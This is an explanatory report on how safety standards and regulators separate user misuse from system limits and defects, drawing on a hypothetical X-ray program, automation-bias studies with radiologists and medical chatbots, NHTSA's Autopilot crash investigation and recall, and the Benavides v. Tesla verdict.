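Suppose a company sells a program that examines chest X-rays of adults and marks suspected pneumonia. The instructions tell radiologists to read each image before looking at the program's marks. The table classifies five things that could happen.

| Event | IEC 62366-1 | ISO 14971 | A measure open to the maker |
|---|---|---|---|
| The program misses pneumonia in an adult | Correct use | A hazard in intended use | Improve the model or narrow its intended use |
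| A radiologist means to check but lets the marks sway the reading | Use error | Foreseeable misuse | Hide the marks until the radiologist has recorded a reading |
| A radiologist skips the reading to save time | Abnormal use, if no reasonable change to the interface would control it | Foreseeable misuse | The same |
| A doctor knowingly uses the program on a child | Abnormal use, on the same condition | Foreseeable misuse | Reject images of children |
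| A hospital clears X-rays with the program alone | Abnormal use, on the same condition | Foreseeable misuse where radiologists are scarce | Require a radiologist to sign off each result |

The missed pneumonia is a capability limit if the program performs as specified. A program that meets a requirement to find 95% of cases will still miss one in twenty. If a software update lowers the detection rate to 80%, the extra misses are due to a fault.

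A radiologist swayed by the program's advice and one who skips the check to save time look identical in the hospital's records, which show only that a radiologist agreed with the program. IEC 62366-1 distinguishes the two by intention, which an investigator can rarely establish. The radiologist may not know either, because someone who first skips a check on purpose can soon be skipping it out of habit. ISO 14971 treats both as foreseeable misuse, and the same change to the interface addresses both. Because that change seems reasonable, a manufacturer that has not tried it can hardly classify the hurried radiologist's behaviour as abnormal use.

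If the program, which is intended for adults, is used on a child, the classification depends on how that happened. ISO lists the patient population among the typical elements of intended use, so a doctor who knowingly uses the program on a child is using it "off-label", which the Johner Institute classes as a specific kind of foreseeable misuse. But if the hospital's computers send every chest X-ray to the program automatically, no one has deliberately violated the intended use. If the image file contains the patient's age and the program still accepts it, that looks more like a functional insufficiency. The program may also be weak on some adults because the company trained and tested it on very few people over 80. A doctor who uses it on an 85-year-old is using it correctly, since the instructions say "adults", and only the company could have known about the weakness.

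In the last case, a required sign-off might not be enough, because a hospital determined to get around it could tell a junior doctor to click "approve" every time. By then the maker probably has no reasonable interface changes left to make, so the third condition for abnormal use is met and most of the responsibility passes to the hospital. ISO 14971 would still require the maker to analyse the practice if it was predictable.

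### Guidance for machine learning

The Association for the Advancement of Medical Instrumentation (AAMI), an American standards body, and its British counterpart BSI produced the first widely used guidance on applying ISO 14971 to machine learning. AAMI (2023) published it as TIR34971, based on a report from the previous year that the FDA had recognised. The British edition, BSI's *Application of BS EN ISO 14971 to machine learning in artificial intelligence* (2023), leaves ISO's process unchanged and focuses on risks that are new or greater with machine learning. One is that a model can learn the wrong lesson from its data. BSI's example is a program that learned to tell wolves from huskies by the snow behind the wolves. Such a program may do well in tests and fail in use, so this flaw is a capability limit that ordinary inspection would not find.

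The guidance also treats "overtrust" as a category of hazard, as TechNation reports, alongside bias, data security and systems that change after sale. This narrows the gap between the two older standards. A maker that lists overtrust as a hazard has to analyse the radiologist who accepts a wrong answer, whether that person was careless, hurried or simply persuaded. (The European Union's AI Act mentions the related problem of automation bias.)

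In June 2026, ISO published an international successor, ISO/TS 24971-2 (*Medical devices*), though some web pages still list it as unpublished. It too leaves the ISO 14971 process unchanged. In the final draft, ISO asked for a risk team that includes people who know the clinical workflow and people trained in usability engineering, who can judge how explanations of the program's output affect its use. In the same draft, ISO told makers to set the criteria a model must meet before testing it, so that the results cannot influence the criteria. Otherwise a maker could lower a criterion after a poor result and accept as a limit what should count as a failure.

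*Medical device manufacturers working with machine learning finally have an ISO-level companion* (2026), by the certification company NSF, reviews the published version of the specification. NSF considers the 15-row table of hazards the most useful part. The table shows how hazards such as overtrust or poor data could lead to harm, and lists measures against them. The specification also adds a six-level scale of autonomy, from manual support to full autonomy with continuous learning, and distinguishes occasional retraining from continuous learning. But NSF finds that the specification identifies problems without developing ways to measure them. For example, manufacturers should watch for a decline in performance after sale, but the specification doesn't define how large a decline should prompt action.

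The specification excludes devices that use large language models or generative AI. The first draft, ISO's *Medical devices* (2025), had no such exclusion in its scope, but ISO added one in the second draft, which members voted on between February and May 2026. NSF objects that language models are machine learning by the specification's own definition, and that the boundary is unclear for a language model restricted to choosing among fixed labels. The exclusion is understandable, since the guidance suits programs with a limited range of outputs and a known right answer, but it leaves out the systems whose advice people may find hardest to judge. ISO 14971 itself still applies to a chatbot that its maker sells for a medical purpose.

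### Experiments on automation bias

Professional experience only partly protects people from wrong advice. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* highlights an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion. The researchers chose a suggested rating for each mammogram, but the radiologists believed the suggestions came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The table shows the share of mammograms that the radiologists rated correctly.

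| Experience | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 59.9 points |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 56.5 points |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 36.8 points |

A maker can use figures like these to work out how accurate an aid has to be. Suppose, for illustration, that inexperienced radiologists would rate 75% of mammograms correctly without help. The aid raises that score by 4.7 points when it is right and lowers it by 55.2 points when it is wrong, so it improves their overall results only if it errs in less than about 8% of cases. For very experienced radiologists with the same unaided score, the limit would be about 20%. The tolerable error rate therefore depends on who uses the aid, and a maker has to estimate how much those users will rely on it before setting an accuracy target.

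The calculation assumes that people respond to errors the same way no matter how rare the errors are, which is doubtful. An aid that was wrong 30% of the time, as this one was after the first ten images, would probably not reach hospitals. Radiologists using a more accurate aid might become less watchful, like the drivers in the invented car example.

A language model also gives reasons in fluent prose, which might make its mistakes more convincing. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls this a plausible concern that the studies it reviewed had not directly tested. In *Trust or Verify?*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) designed a randomised trial to measure automation bias in physicians using ChatGPT-4o. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* explains that the trial compares physicians who receive erroneous recommendations with physicians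 who receive error-free ones. Both groups have training in AI and may ignore the model. The comparison separates the effect of the errors from the effect of having a chatbot, and the voluntary use is closer to hospital practice than an experiment in which everyone sees a suggestion.

*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, describes a simulation with 223 health professionals in which incorrect AI advice reduced participants' accuracy to well below what they achieved without AI. Junior staff and non-specialists were more likely to agree with wrong answers, and people deferred more when an answer was hard to verify. Explanations did not reliably help and sometimes increased trust in wrong recommendations. A maker that adds explanations as a safeguard therefore needs to test whether they make users more or less critical of the advice.

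Evidence from real consultations is more reassuring. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared notes from physicians who had a chatbot's help with notes from those who did not. A statistical classifier could barely tell them apart, and the notes showed no significant differences in diagnosis, tests ordered or treatment, so the physicians do not seem to have copied the chatbot wholesale. But the comparison did not test how they would have responded to a wrong recommendation, which is the situation the experiments found dangerous.

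Physicians can also make too little use of good advice. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave some physicians a language model and left others with their usual resources. As *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* recounts, the 50 physicians had an hour for up to six cases. Those with the model scored 76% and those without it 74%, a difference that was not statistically significant. The model alone scored 16 percentage points above the physicians without it, so the physicians who had it gained little of the benefit it could have provided. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites later work in which physicians seemed to gain more after training in AI, or when the model was part of a collaborative routine.

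### A chatbot that did better without its users

The same loss is larger among the general public. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 1,298 people in Britain. Doctors wrote ten scenarios about conditions ranging from a common cold to bleeding around the brain, and agreed on the right response to each from five options, from self-care to calling an ambulance. Other doctors listed the conditions a patient should consider in each scenario. Participants read a scenario as if it were happening to them, chose a response and named the relevant conditions. Three groups each had a different chatbot, based on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. A fourth group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly search engines and trusted websites such as the National Health Service's.

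When the researchers gave the models the full scenarios, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right response 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time and chose the right response less than 44.2% of the time. They were no better at choosing a response than the fourth group, which had no chatbot, and they were worse at naming conditions. The fourth group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times higher.

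Bean and colleagues found that knowledge was lost at two points. The models mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of the conversations, so roughly 26 percentage points were lost because the model did not get, or did not correctly use, the information in the scenario. At least another 34 points were lost between the conversation and the participant's answer. In a sample of 30 conversations, 16 began with a message that left out important details, and in only seven of those did the user supply more later. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. Of the conditions that users went on to name, 38.7% were correct, so users were hardly better than chance at picking out the correct suggestions.

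The hazard here arguably lies in the interaction between model and user, so neither "model limit" nor "user error" describes it well. The models had the medical knowledge, as their results when tested without users show. The users were following their instructions, and a patient who doesn't mention a stiff neck usually doesn't know that it matters. An analyst who examines the model and the user separately would therefore find nothing seriously wrong with either.

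There is a good case for the opposing reading, that an interface which fails ordinary users is itself a functional insufficiency. Doctors do not expect patients to know which symptoms matter, so they ask, and Bean and colleagues say that medical chatbots will need the same skill. A chatbot that answers an incomplete description without asking for the rest lacks an ability its task requires, and the incomplete description is the triggering condition, much as low sun is for a camera. Inconsistent answers were a plainer fault in the models. Two users sent very similar descriptions of a brain haemorrhage, and one was told to seek emergency care while the other was told to lie down in a dark room. IEC 62366-1 supports a similar conclusion. Under that standard, a patient who leaves out a symptom commits a use error, which counts as normal use and often points to a flaw in the interface.

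The fourth group's results partly support this reading. Participants with search engines were better at naming conditions than those with chatbots, which suggests that the task was not simply too hard for laypeople. But all four groups did about equally badly at choosing a response, so part of the difficulty may have little to do with chatbots. Some behaviour was also beyond any designer's control, such as one participant's decision to withhold information and test the model with it later. A chatbot that presented its suggestions more forcefully would not have helped much, because two-thirds of them were wrong.

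The opposing reading seems right about who has to act, because a company can teach a chatbot to ask better questions but cannot retrain the public. But engineers who hear "insufficiency" may go back to testing the model alone, which would not have revealed this problem. Bean and colleagues compared their participants' results with the models' scores on 236 medical licensing exam questions about the same conditions. In several cases the models scored above 80% on the questions while their users scored below 20% on the matching scenario. They also replaced the participants with a language model playing the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people, and their results did not predict which scenarios real people would find hard.

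The experiment is limited because its participants were not ill or frightened and its models, from 2024, are long out of date. Newer models have more medical knowledge and may be better at questioning users, but Bean and colleagues warn that higher scores might only widen the gap between a model's performance alone and its performance with users. They recommend testing medical chatbots with real people before deployment. IEC 62366-1 already requires such tests for medical devices. A company can avoid that requirement if it offers a general-purpose chatbot and does not present it as a medical device, even though one in six American adults consults a chatbot about health at least once a month and some users' families have sued chatbot companies.

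## Tesla Autopilot: the US regulator's review of 956 crashes

Between 2021 and 2024, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) investigated crashes involving Tesla's Autopilot. It had to separate capability limits from misuse using video, vehicle logs and Tesla's own reports. It concluded that drivers had misused the system and that the system had a safety defect.

Autopilot combines two functions. Traffic-Aware Cruise Control holds a set speed and slows for the vehicle in front, and Autosteer keeps the car in its lane. Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-838* (2023) describes both as Level 2 features that require drivers to keep their hands on the wheel at all times, watch the road and intervene when necessary. Tesla intended the basic version of Autosteer for controlled-access highways, which have ramps instead of junctions, but drivers could switch it on elsewhere.

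### How the investigators sorted the crashes

NHTSA opened its inquiry in August 2021, after eleven crashes in which Teslas hit vehicles stopped at emergency scenes, and expanded it in June 2022 as investigation EA22002. According to NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), investigators reviewed 956 crashes that initially appeared to involve Autopilot. They used on-board video, data recorders and logs to analyse in detail 446 crashes that occurred between January 2018 and August 2022. For the other 510, which occurred over the following year, they relied mainly on Tesla's written accounts and had video and logs for only some.

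NHTSA set aside 489 of the 956 crashes. Another vehicle was at fault in 165, and 131 had too little information to assess. In 81, Autopilot was not fully engaged or the crash was unrelated to it. Another 75 involved a test version of Full Self-Driving, Tesla's system for automating more of the driving, and 37 were miscellaneous. NHTSA sorted the remaining 467 into three groups by how the crashes happened. The last column of the table classifies these groups using terms from the engineering standards.

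| Group | Detailed analysis | Supplement | Total | Fatal crashes | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontal collision | 143 | 68 | 211 | 13 | A detection limit combined with a disengaged driver |
| Loss of traction | 53 | 92 | 145 | 0 | Mainly a capability limit |
| Inadvertent override | 55 | 56 | 111 | 0 | A use error invited by the design |

NHTSA considered the conclusions of the two analyses similar, but the mix of crashes differed. Frontal collisions made up 57% of the classified crashes in the detailed analysis and 31% in the supplement. This difference may reflect how the agency learned of the crashes as much as any change in the kinds of crashes that occurred.

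### Frontal collisions

In a typical frontal collision, the car approached something Autopilot could not detect or plan a path around, and the driver did not react either. Because neither slowed the car, the impact was often severe. The 13 fatal crashes in this group killed 14 people. That count is a minimum because four of the fatal crashes that investigators set aside had too little information to classify.

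For 109 of the 143 frontal collisions in the detailed analysis, NHTSA could measure how long an attentive driver would have been able to see the hazard.

| Time the hazard was visible | Crashes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds or more | 19 | 17% |
| 5 to 10 seconds | 40 | 37% |
| 2 to 5 seconds | 42 | 39% |
| Less than 2 seconds | 8 | 7% |

In 59 crashes, the driver had at least five seconds to react. A car at 110 km/h covers about 150 metres in that time. The investigators could establish how drivers responded in 135 crashes. Drivers braked less than a second before impact or not at all in 82% of these, and steered that late or not at all in 78%.

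These figures cannot show how often people using Autopilot stop watching the road. Drivers who noticed the hazard and braked in time did not crash, so they are not in the sample. Any collection of crashes into plainly visible obstacles will include many inattentive drivers, whatever the car.

The attention checks provide stronger evidence against the design. NHTSA's *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2022) covers 16 crashes at emergency or roadworks scenes. Where video existed, the scene had been visible for an average of eight seconds before impact. In the eleven crashes with further data, every car had detected the driver's hands on the wheel, yet no driver took evasive action between five and two seconds before impact. Nine of the eleven cars gave no attention alert until the final minute before the crash, and four of those nine gave none during the last period of Autopilot use.

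The pattern extended beyond emergency scenes. In 37 of 43 crashes of various kinds with detailed logs, drivers had their hands on the wheel in the final second. These drivers had met Tesla's own test of engagement, but they were still misusing Autopilot, because Tesla told them to watch the road as well as hold the wheel. The car mostly checked for hands on the wheel because that was easier to measure, but a driver can rest a hand on the wheel while looking at a phone.

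Under ISO 21448, the weak check on driver attention would be a functional insufficiency in its own right, as would the failure to detect the obstacle. Handing control back to the driver did not solve the problem either, because in the 16 crashes at emergency and roadworks scenes, Autopilot did so less than a second before impact on average.

In a fatal crash in Warrenton, Virginia, in July 2023, a Model Y travelling at highway speed hit the side of a lorry that was turning across its path. NHTSA judged that an attentive driver would have seen the lorry in time. The road also had cross traffic, so it was not the kind for which Tesla had designed Autosteer. Under ISO 21448, using Autosteer there was direct misuse and failing to watch the road was indirect misuse, and both depended on the car allowing them.

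### Loss of traction and inadvertent override

Driver attention matters less when a car loses traction. In the 53 such crashes in the detailed analysis, Autosteer was in use on a wet or otherwise slippery road, and the car generally left its lane almost at once, often hitting a barrier. The slippery road was the triggering condition, and the system could not keep the car under control on it.

Misuse was also a factor. According to NHTSA's closing summary, *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), these drivers were using Autopilot outside Tesla's recommendations. In 2022, NHTSA reported that about a quarter of 106 crashes it had examined closely happened mainly because drivers used the system on roads or in weather that the owner's manual warned about. But rain can start long after a driver switches Autopilot on, and the system kept operating. Tesla later released a software update to reduce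 crashes caused by hydroplaning, in which tyres ride up on a film of water. That suggests the company could reduce at least part of the problem itself.

Inadvertent override happened when a driver turned the wheel hard enough to cancel Autosteer without realising it. Cruise control stayed on, so the car held its speed while nobody steered. Of the 55 such crashes in the detailed analysis, 43 occurred less than five seconds after the override. In IEC 62366-1 terms, this is a use error. Engineers call the underlying problem mode confusion, meaning that a person is mistaken about what the automation is doing.

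NHTSA attributed these crashes to the combination of disengaged drivers and Autopilot's design. An attentive driver would probably have noticed the car drifting. But Autopilot resisted manual steering and switched Autosteer off if the driver persisted, which could leave the car without steering assistance for the rest of the journey. The rival systems that NHTSA tested suspended lane-centring and then resumed it automatically.

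### The missing crash rate

NHTSA did not establish how often cars crash on Autopilot. Tesla receives crash data over the mobile network only if the car has a signal and its antenna survives. It also receives data mainly for crashes that set off an airbag or another explosive safety device, and airbags deploy in 18% of the crashes that US police report. The investigators found Autopilot crashes that Tesla had not learned of through these transmissions. Tesla's published safety figures generally have the same limitation, because they give miles driven per deployment of an airbag or other such device.

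Tesla may have more crash reports than other manufacturers partly because its cars send more data. Most of the rivals that NHTSA questioned learn of crashes mainly when customers file claims, so comparing report counts would not help. The agency therefore also examined the circumstances of each crash, including how long the hazard was visible and whether the driver could reasonably have avoided it.

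NHTSA's evidence supports the conclusion that many of these crashes were avoidable and that Autopilot's design made them more likely. That seems sufficient to decide whether Tesla should change the design. It would not be enough to decide whether Autopilot should exist, because it doesn't establish whether driving with Autopilot is more or less dangerous than driving without it. A system could prevent more crashes than it causes and still contribute to hundreds that a better attention check would have prevented.

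### Why foreseeable misuse counted as a defect

NHTSA had explained in 2022 that a driver's misuse "does not necessarily preclude a system defect", particularly if the behaviour is foreseeable from the system's design or operation. A Level 2 system depends on a person's supervision to operate safely, so a design that undermines supervision makes the system itself less safe. On this view, a manufacturer that relies more on the driver has to do more to keep the driver involved.

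Two years later, NHTSA found that Tesla had combined weak checks on driver attention with a system that was easy to switch on and took a great deal of control. The agency said this created a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of Autopilot and what it could do. Either the weak checks or the system's design might have been tolerable alone, but drivers tend to relax when a system seldom needs correction, and Tesla's checks did little to prevent that.

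The comparison with rivals made it harder to argue that such misuse was unavoidable. NHTSA had requested information from twelve other manufacturers and tested some of their systems, and it described Tesla as an industry outlier. It also criticised the name "Autopilot", which it thought suggested a car that drives itself and encouraged drivers to trust it too much. Rivals used words such as "assist" or "team", which present the driver as a participant. A California judge ruled in December 2025 that Tesla had marketed Autopilot deceptively, according to a news report cited in a letter from Senator Markey's office.

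NHTSA does not treat every predictable mistake as a defect. One petitioner argued that Tesla's controls differ from those of petrol cars in ways that make drivers more likely to press the wrong pedal, but NHTSA (2026) denied the petition. The agency noted that such controls are common in electric cars and that the vehicles had responded properly to what their drivers did, according to Teslarati's *Tesla gets a big win regarding 2.2 million vehicle sudden acceleration recall*. In December 2026 it denied another petition, about an alleged electronic flaw causing sudden acceleration, because the likely cause was driver error.

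Comparison with other manufacturers therefore counted against Tesla over Autopilot and in its favour over the pedals. Such comparison is a practical way to decide what a manufacturer could reasonably have done, but it doesn't reveal a poor choice that every manufacturer makes.

### The recall and Tesla's position

On December 12, 2023, Tesla filed recall 23V838, which covered 2,031,220 cars, nearly all the Teslas on US roads. The company acknowledged that in certain circumstances Autosteer's controls "may not be sufficient to prevent driver misuse". It also said that it did not agree with NHTSA's analysis and was recalling the cars voluntarily to resolve the investigation. Tesla maintained that the driver is responsible for the car's movement whenever Autosteer is on, and noted that the system already had several controls to monitor driver engagement.

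Tesla sent the remedy to the cars as a software update. NHTSA's letter to the company, *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024), lists the remedy's five parts.

| Problem | Tesla's change |
|---|---|
| Drivers do not realise that Autosteer is off | An optional setting in which an accidental override also cancels cruise control, so that the car slows noticeably |
| Drivers can use Autopilot away from highways | Stricter attention requirements near traffic lights and signs away from highways |
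| Drivers disengage as soon as Autopilot is on | Closer monitoring just after activation |
| Drivers disengage later in the journey | A one-week suspension after repeated forced shutdowns of Autopilot |
| Alerts are hard to notice | Larger text, placed higher on the screen in two models |

The first change comes closest to inherently safe design, because it removes the state in which the car maintains its speed but does not steer. But it was off by default in cars already on the road, and drivers could turn it on and off through a menu, even while driving. The other four changes monitor, warn or penalise the driver. None of the five prevents drivers from using Autopilot on roads Tesla did not design it for.

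### The follow-up inquiry

NHTSA closed EA22002 on April 25, 2024, and the same day opened another inquiry, RQ24009, into whether the recall had worked. NHTSA had already identified 20 crashes of cars with the new software: nine frontal collisions, six losses of traction and five inadvertent overrides. Its *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) records no injuries or deaths in these crashes.

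The count of 20 crashes in a little over four months is not comparable with the supplement's count of 216 in the three groups in about a year. The pace is far lower, but the later count was preliminary, and many cars received the update only partway through the period. The agency asked Tesla for weekly mileage with and without the remedy so that it could calculate a crash rate.

NHTSA tested the old and new software with the cabin camera covered and could find no difference in when the warnings began. Covering the camera is arguably deliberate abuse, but some Teslas have no cabin camera. If the result also applies to those cars, their owners may have gained little from this part of the recall. The agency also asked why Tesla had left related fixes, including the hydroplaning update, out of the recall. Phil Koopman, who studies automated driving at Carnegie Mellon University, told reporters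 that Tesla had tried to do "the least possible remedy" (Fortune, 2024).

By the end of 2025, Tesla had updated 2,007,492 cars, almost 99% of those recalled, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). Whether the update reduced crashes remains unknown. RecallCheck's *NHTSA Investigations*, a listing based on the agency's data, still showed NHTSA's investigation RQ24009 as open in spring 2026, and the agency had published no findings by early December.

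The misuse seems to have continued. In September 2026, Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi asked the government to act on foreseeable misuse of Autopilot and Full Self-Driving. He cited 43 videos that appeared to show people asleep in moving Teslas, 17 of them from that year, as CNA's *House Democrat urges US action over sleeping Tesla drivers* reports. The videos show that the safeguards can fail, but not how often. Tesla has said both systems require "fully attentive" drivers with their hands on the wheel.

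### Limiting where automation can operate

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but cannot enforce its recommendations, has favoured a more direct measure since 2017, when it asked Tesla and five other manufacturers to limit automated control to the conditions for which they had designed it. It also asked NHTSA to develop a way to verify those limits, and the manufacturers to develop better ways of sensing whether drivers are engaged. The NTSB's *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems and Automated Driving Systems* still listed the request for limits as open in April 2026.

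Such a limit would block one kind of direct misuse instead of discouraging it. Autosteer would not start on a road with cross traffic, even if the driver had not read the manual. The limit would have drawbacks. Maps contain errors, some drivers may benefit from assistance on ordinary roads, and a sudden shutdown at the end of a highway could surprise an inattentive driver. The limit would not have prevented the 16 crashes at emergency and roadworks scenes, all of which happened on controlled-access highways. The lack of such a limit was also at issue in the litigation over a 2019 crash in Key Largo, Florida.

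Two crashes involving Ford's BlueCruise show that better monitoring is not a complete answer either. BlueCruise lets drivers take their hands off the wheel and uses a camera to check where they are looking. In early 2024, two Fords using it hit stationary vehicles at more than 110 km/h, in San Antonio and Philadelphia, killing three people. Neither the cars nor their drivers braked or steered before impact. NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode and Stationary* (2026) attributes the lack of response partly to overreliance, though the Philadelphia driver was also impaired and speeding. The cars' collision avoidance systems probably could not have handled these situations.

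With Ford's camera, a brief glance at the road reset the timer for distraction alerts, so a driver could look away repeatedly without setting one off. The camera also could not tell whether a driver was watching the road or a phone held in the same line of sight. The NTSB recommended national performance standards for driver monitoring and a requirement that new Level 2 cars detect both kinds of inattention.

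## Benavides v. Tesla: a jury divides the fault

A regulator can find both driver misuse and a system defect without saying how much each contributed, but a civil jury may have to assign each a percentage. In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami did so for a 2019 crash in Key Largo, Florida, and found Tesla 33% responsible. Jalopnik's *Tesla Must Pay $243 Million Judgement Over Fatal 2019 Autopilot Crash* describes the verdict as the first by a federal jury over a fatal Autopilot crash.

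### The crash

Judge Beth Bloom's pretrial *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, 2025) sets out the agreed facts. On the night of April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S along Card Sound Road, a mostly unlit two-lane road a few miles from his home. He had switched on Autopilot, which limited its cruise control to 45 mph (72 km/h) on such roads. McGee pressed the accelerator and sped up to 62 mph (100 km/h) while Autopilot continued to steer.

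He then dropped his phone and reached down for it. The road ended at a T-junction with a stop sign and a flashing red light. The car went straight through and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck two people standing beside it. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, aged 22, and seriously injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

McGee told the police that he had looked down and run the stop sign. He agreed that if he had been looking, he would have had a clear view of the junction for at least 1,000 feet, or about 11 seconds at his speed. The car had detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, but it sounded no alarm about them and did not brake. About 66 seconds before the impact, the screen showed a message that cruise control would not brake while McGee was overriding it. The two sides disagreed about whether pressing the accelerator had also disabled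 automatic emergency braking.

### What the plaintiffs said was wrong with the car

Benavides's estate and Angulo sued Tesla, arguing that Autopilot's design was defective in three ways and that Tesla had not adequately warned drivers. The table classifies these claims using the engineering standards' terms and adds the answers Tesla (2025) gave in a post-trial motion.

| Claim | Kind of problem | Tesla's answer |
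|---|---|---|
| Autopilot worked on a road outside its operational design domain | Direct misuse that the car allowed | Drivers decide where to use it, and only one 2019 car had such a limit |
| Autopilot checked for hands on the wheel, not eyes on the road | Indirect misuse that the car did not detect | This was normal practice, and only four cars used cameras |
| The car detected obstacles but neither warned nor braked | Capability limit | No 2019 car could have prevented this crash |
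| The warnings were inadequate or hard to find | Misuse through misunderstanding | The warnings were clear, and McGee never read the manual |

The plaintiffs also claimed a manufacturing defect, which in Florida law means that something went wrong in making one particular product. This is close to what engineers call a fault. The plaintiffs had no evidence that McGee's car differed from Tesla's design, but they suggested that mistakes in developing AI software might count as manufacturing defects. Judge Bloom rejected the claim. A weakness in every copy of the software is part of the design, so the legal category follows the engineering distinction between faults and insufficiencies quite closely.

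A claim of negligent misrepresentation also failed, because Benavides and Angulo were bystanders who had not relied on anything Tesla said. If anyone relied on Tesla's statements, it was McGee.

### When the possibility of misuse becomes a defect

In the order, Judge Bloom decided which expert evidence the jury could hear and which claims had enough support to go to trial, but not whether Autopilot was defective. Tesla argued that the plaintiffs were calling Autopilot defective merely because it "does not prevent drivers from being irresponsible". If that had been their argument, it would have been weak, since almost any product can be misused.

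According to Judge Bloom's order, Alan Moore, a forensic engineer who testified for the plaintiffs, inferred a defect from evidence that Tesla could easily have limited drivers' misuse of Autopilot in 2019 and chose not to. He did not base this inference on the fact that drivers could use Autopilot in ways Tesla had not intended.

The car's navigation system could identify the class of road, its curves and its speed limit, and Autopilot already used such information to restrict speed. The software could also make Autosteer unavailable, and Tesla could have done this on Card Sound Road. The NTSB had recommended limits of this kind two years earlier, and at least one other manufacturer had them. Tesla already prevented drivers from using Autosteer with an unfastened seat belt, an open door or the headlights off. Because the company overrode drivers' judgement in those situations, it was harder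 for it to argue that the choice of road had to be theirs alone.

The reasoning resembles the third condition for abnormal use in the medical standard IEC 62366-1, which a maker cannot meet while it still has a reasonable way to control the risk. Moore's argument also depends on what the maker could have done, and McGee's carelessness does not refute it.

Tesla pointed out that of the more than 70 car models with driver assistance in 2019, only the Cadillac CT6 restricted it by location. The Cadillac let drivers take their hands off the wheel, which arguably called for stricter limits. Tesla added that its system followed lane markings instead of maps, and that a location limit would deny drivers a useful safety feature on other roads. Guidance from SAE, the engineering society that defines the levels of automation, also left it to the driver to decide when to use a Level 2 system. Judge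 Bloom held that following industry practice is evidence of a sound design but does not prove it. That seems right, because otherwise an industry could make a dangerous feature acceptable just by adopting it.

The judge did not let the jury hear the opinions of Moore, one of the plaintiffs' experts, on extra training and "beta" software, because Moore could not say what training would have prevented the crash or why beta software was more dangerous than a finished version.

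### The consumer expectation test

Florida courts can use the consumer expectation test to judge a product's design. Under this test, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when used as intended or in another way the manufacturer could reasonably foresee. Because this definition covers foreseeable misuse, a company cannot end the case just by showing that the customer used the product wrongly. However, Florida law does not make a manufacturer liable for every foreseeable accident.

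An alternative, the risk-utility test, depends on whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the danger. Judge Bloom held that the plaintiffs could rely on consumer expectations without proposing such a design. This ruling mattered most for the claim that the car should have warned or braked, because neither of the plaintiffs' experts could name a 2019 car that would have done so.

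Moore listed the likely reasons for the failure, including the Tahoe's sideways position, the poor light and the Tesla's speed. Under ISO 21448, these would be triggering conditions. Tesla's expert, Ryan Harrington, tested three rival cars at night at about 60 mph, and Tesla said none of the 2019 cars it tested could have avoided the crash. Harrington ran the tests without the rivals' steering and cruise-control assistance, reasoning that McGee had overridden Autopilot. Judge Bloom let the jury weigh that difference, but excluded a daylight test at 25 mph as too unlike the crash.

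A rough calculation suggests that there was time to act on what the car had detected. It registered the stop sign 61 metres ahead, and measurements from a reconstruction by Tesla's experts put the Tahoe about 40 metres beyond the sign. At 100 km/h, the car would cover those 100 or so metres in a little under four seconds. Hard braking from that speed takes about 50 metres, so a car that braked immediately could have stopped. A driver who took a second and a half to respond to an alarm would have travelled about 40 metres before braking and only just avoided the Tahoe.

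However, a system that detects an object may still be unable to determine whether to brake for it. Tesla said the detections came from a "shadow mode", which gathered data for future features and could not control the car. It also said that braking for objects outside the lane would cause false alarms and new collisions. An engineer would want to know how often these would happen before calling the missing function a defect, but the consumer expectation test does not require that figure.

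The test makes advertising important instead. Tesla stated in a 2016 video that the person in the driver's seat was there only for legal reasons. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, said that year that the radar would detect any large or dense object and that braking probably worked better with Autopilot on. There was no evidence that McGee had seen the video or heard Musk's statements, but this did not matter because the test concerns an ordinary consumer, not a particular driver.

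The evidence about ordinary consumers was mixed. In a survey that Tesla commissioned in Germany, 47 of 675 drivers, or 7%, thought the car could drive itself. Having that many mistaken drivers on the road is worrying, but about 93% did not share the belief. Tesla's best argument may have been that few people would expect a car to stop while they are pressing the accelerator. The plaintiffs could answer that Autopilot was still steering and that people expect a car to at least sound an alarm when it detects an obstacle.

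The consumer expectation test can therefore make a capability limit a legal defect even if no competitor has overcome it. Florida law moderates this by requiring juries to consider the state of the art when the product was made. A company also has some control over the outcome, since it can lower consumers' expectations much faster than it can improve its software.

### Why the manual did not end the case

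Tesla's manual told drivers to use Autosteer only on highways and limited-access roads, and only while paying full attention. It also warned that relying on cruise control to avoid a collision could cause serious injury or death. McGee testified that he had never looked at the manual. In Florida, a claim that a warning was inadequate normally fails if the user never read the warning, because better wording would have made no difference.

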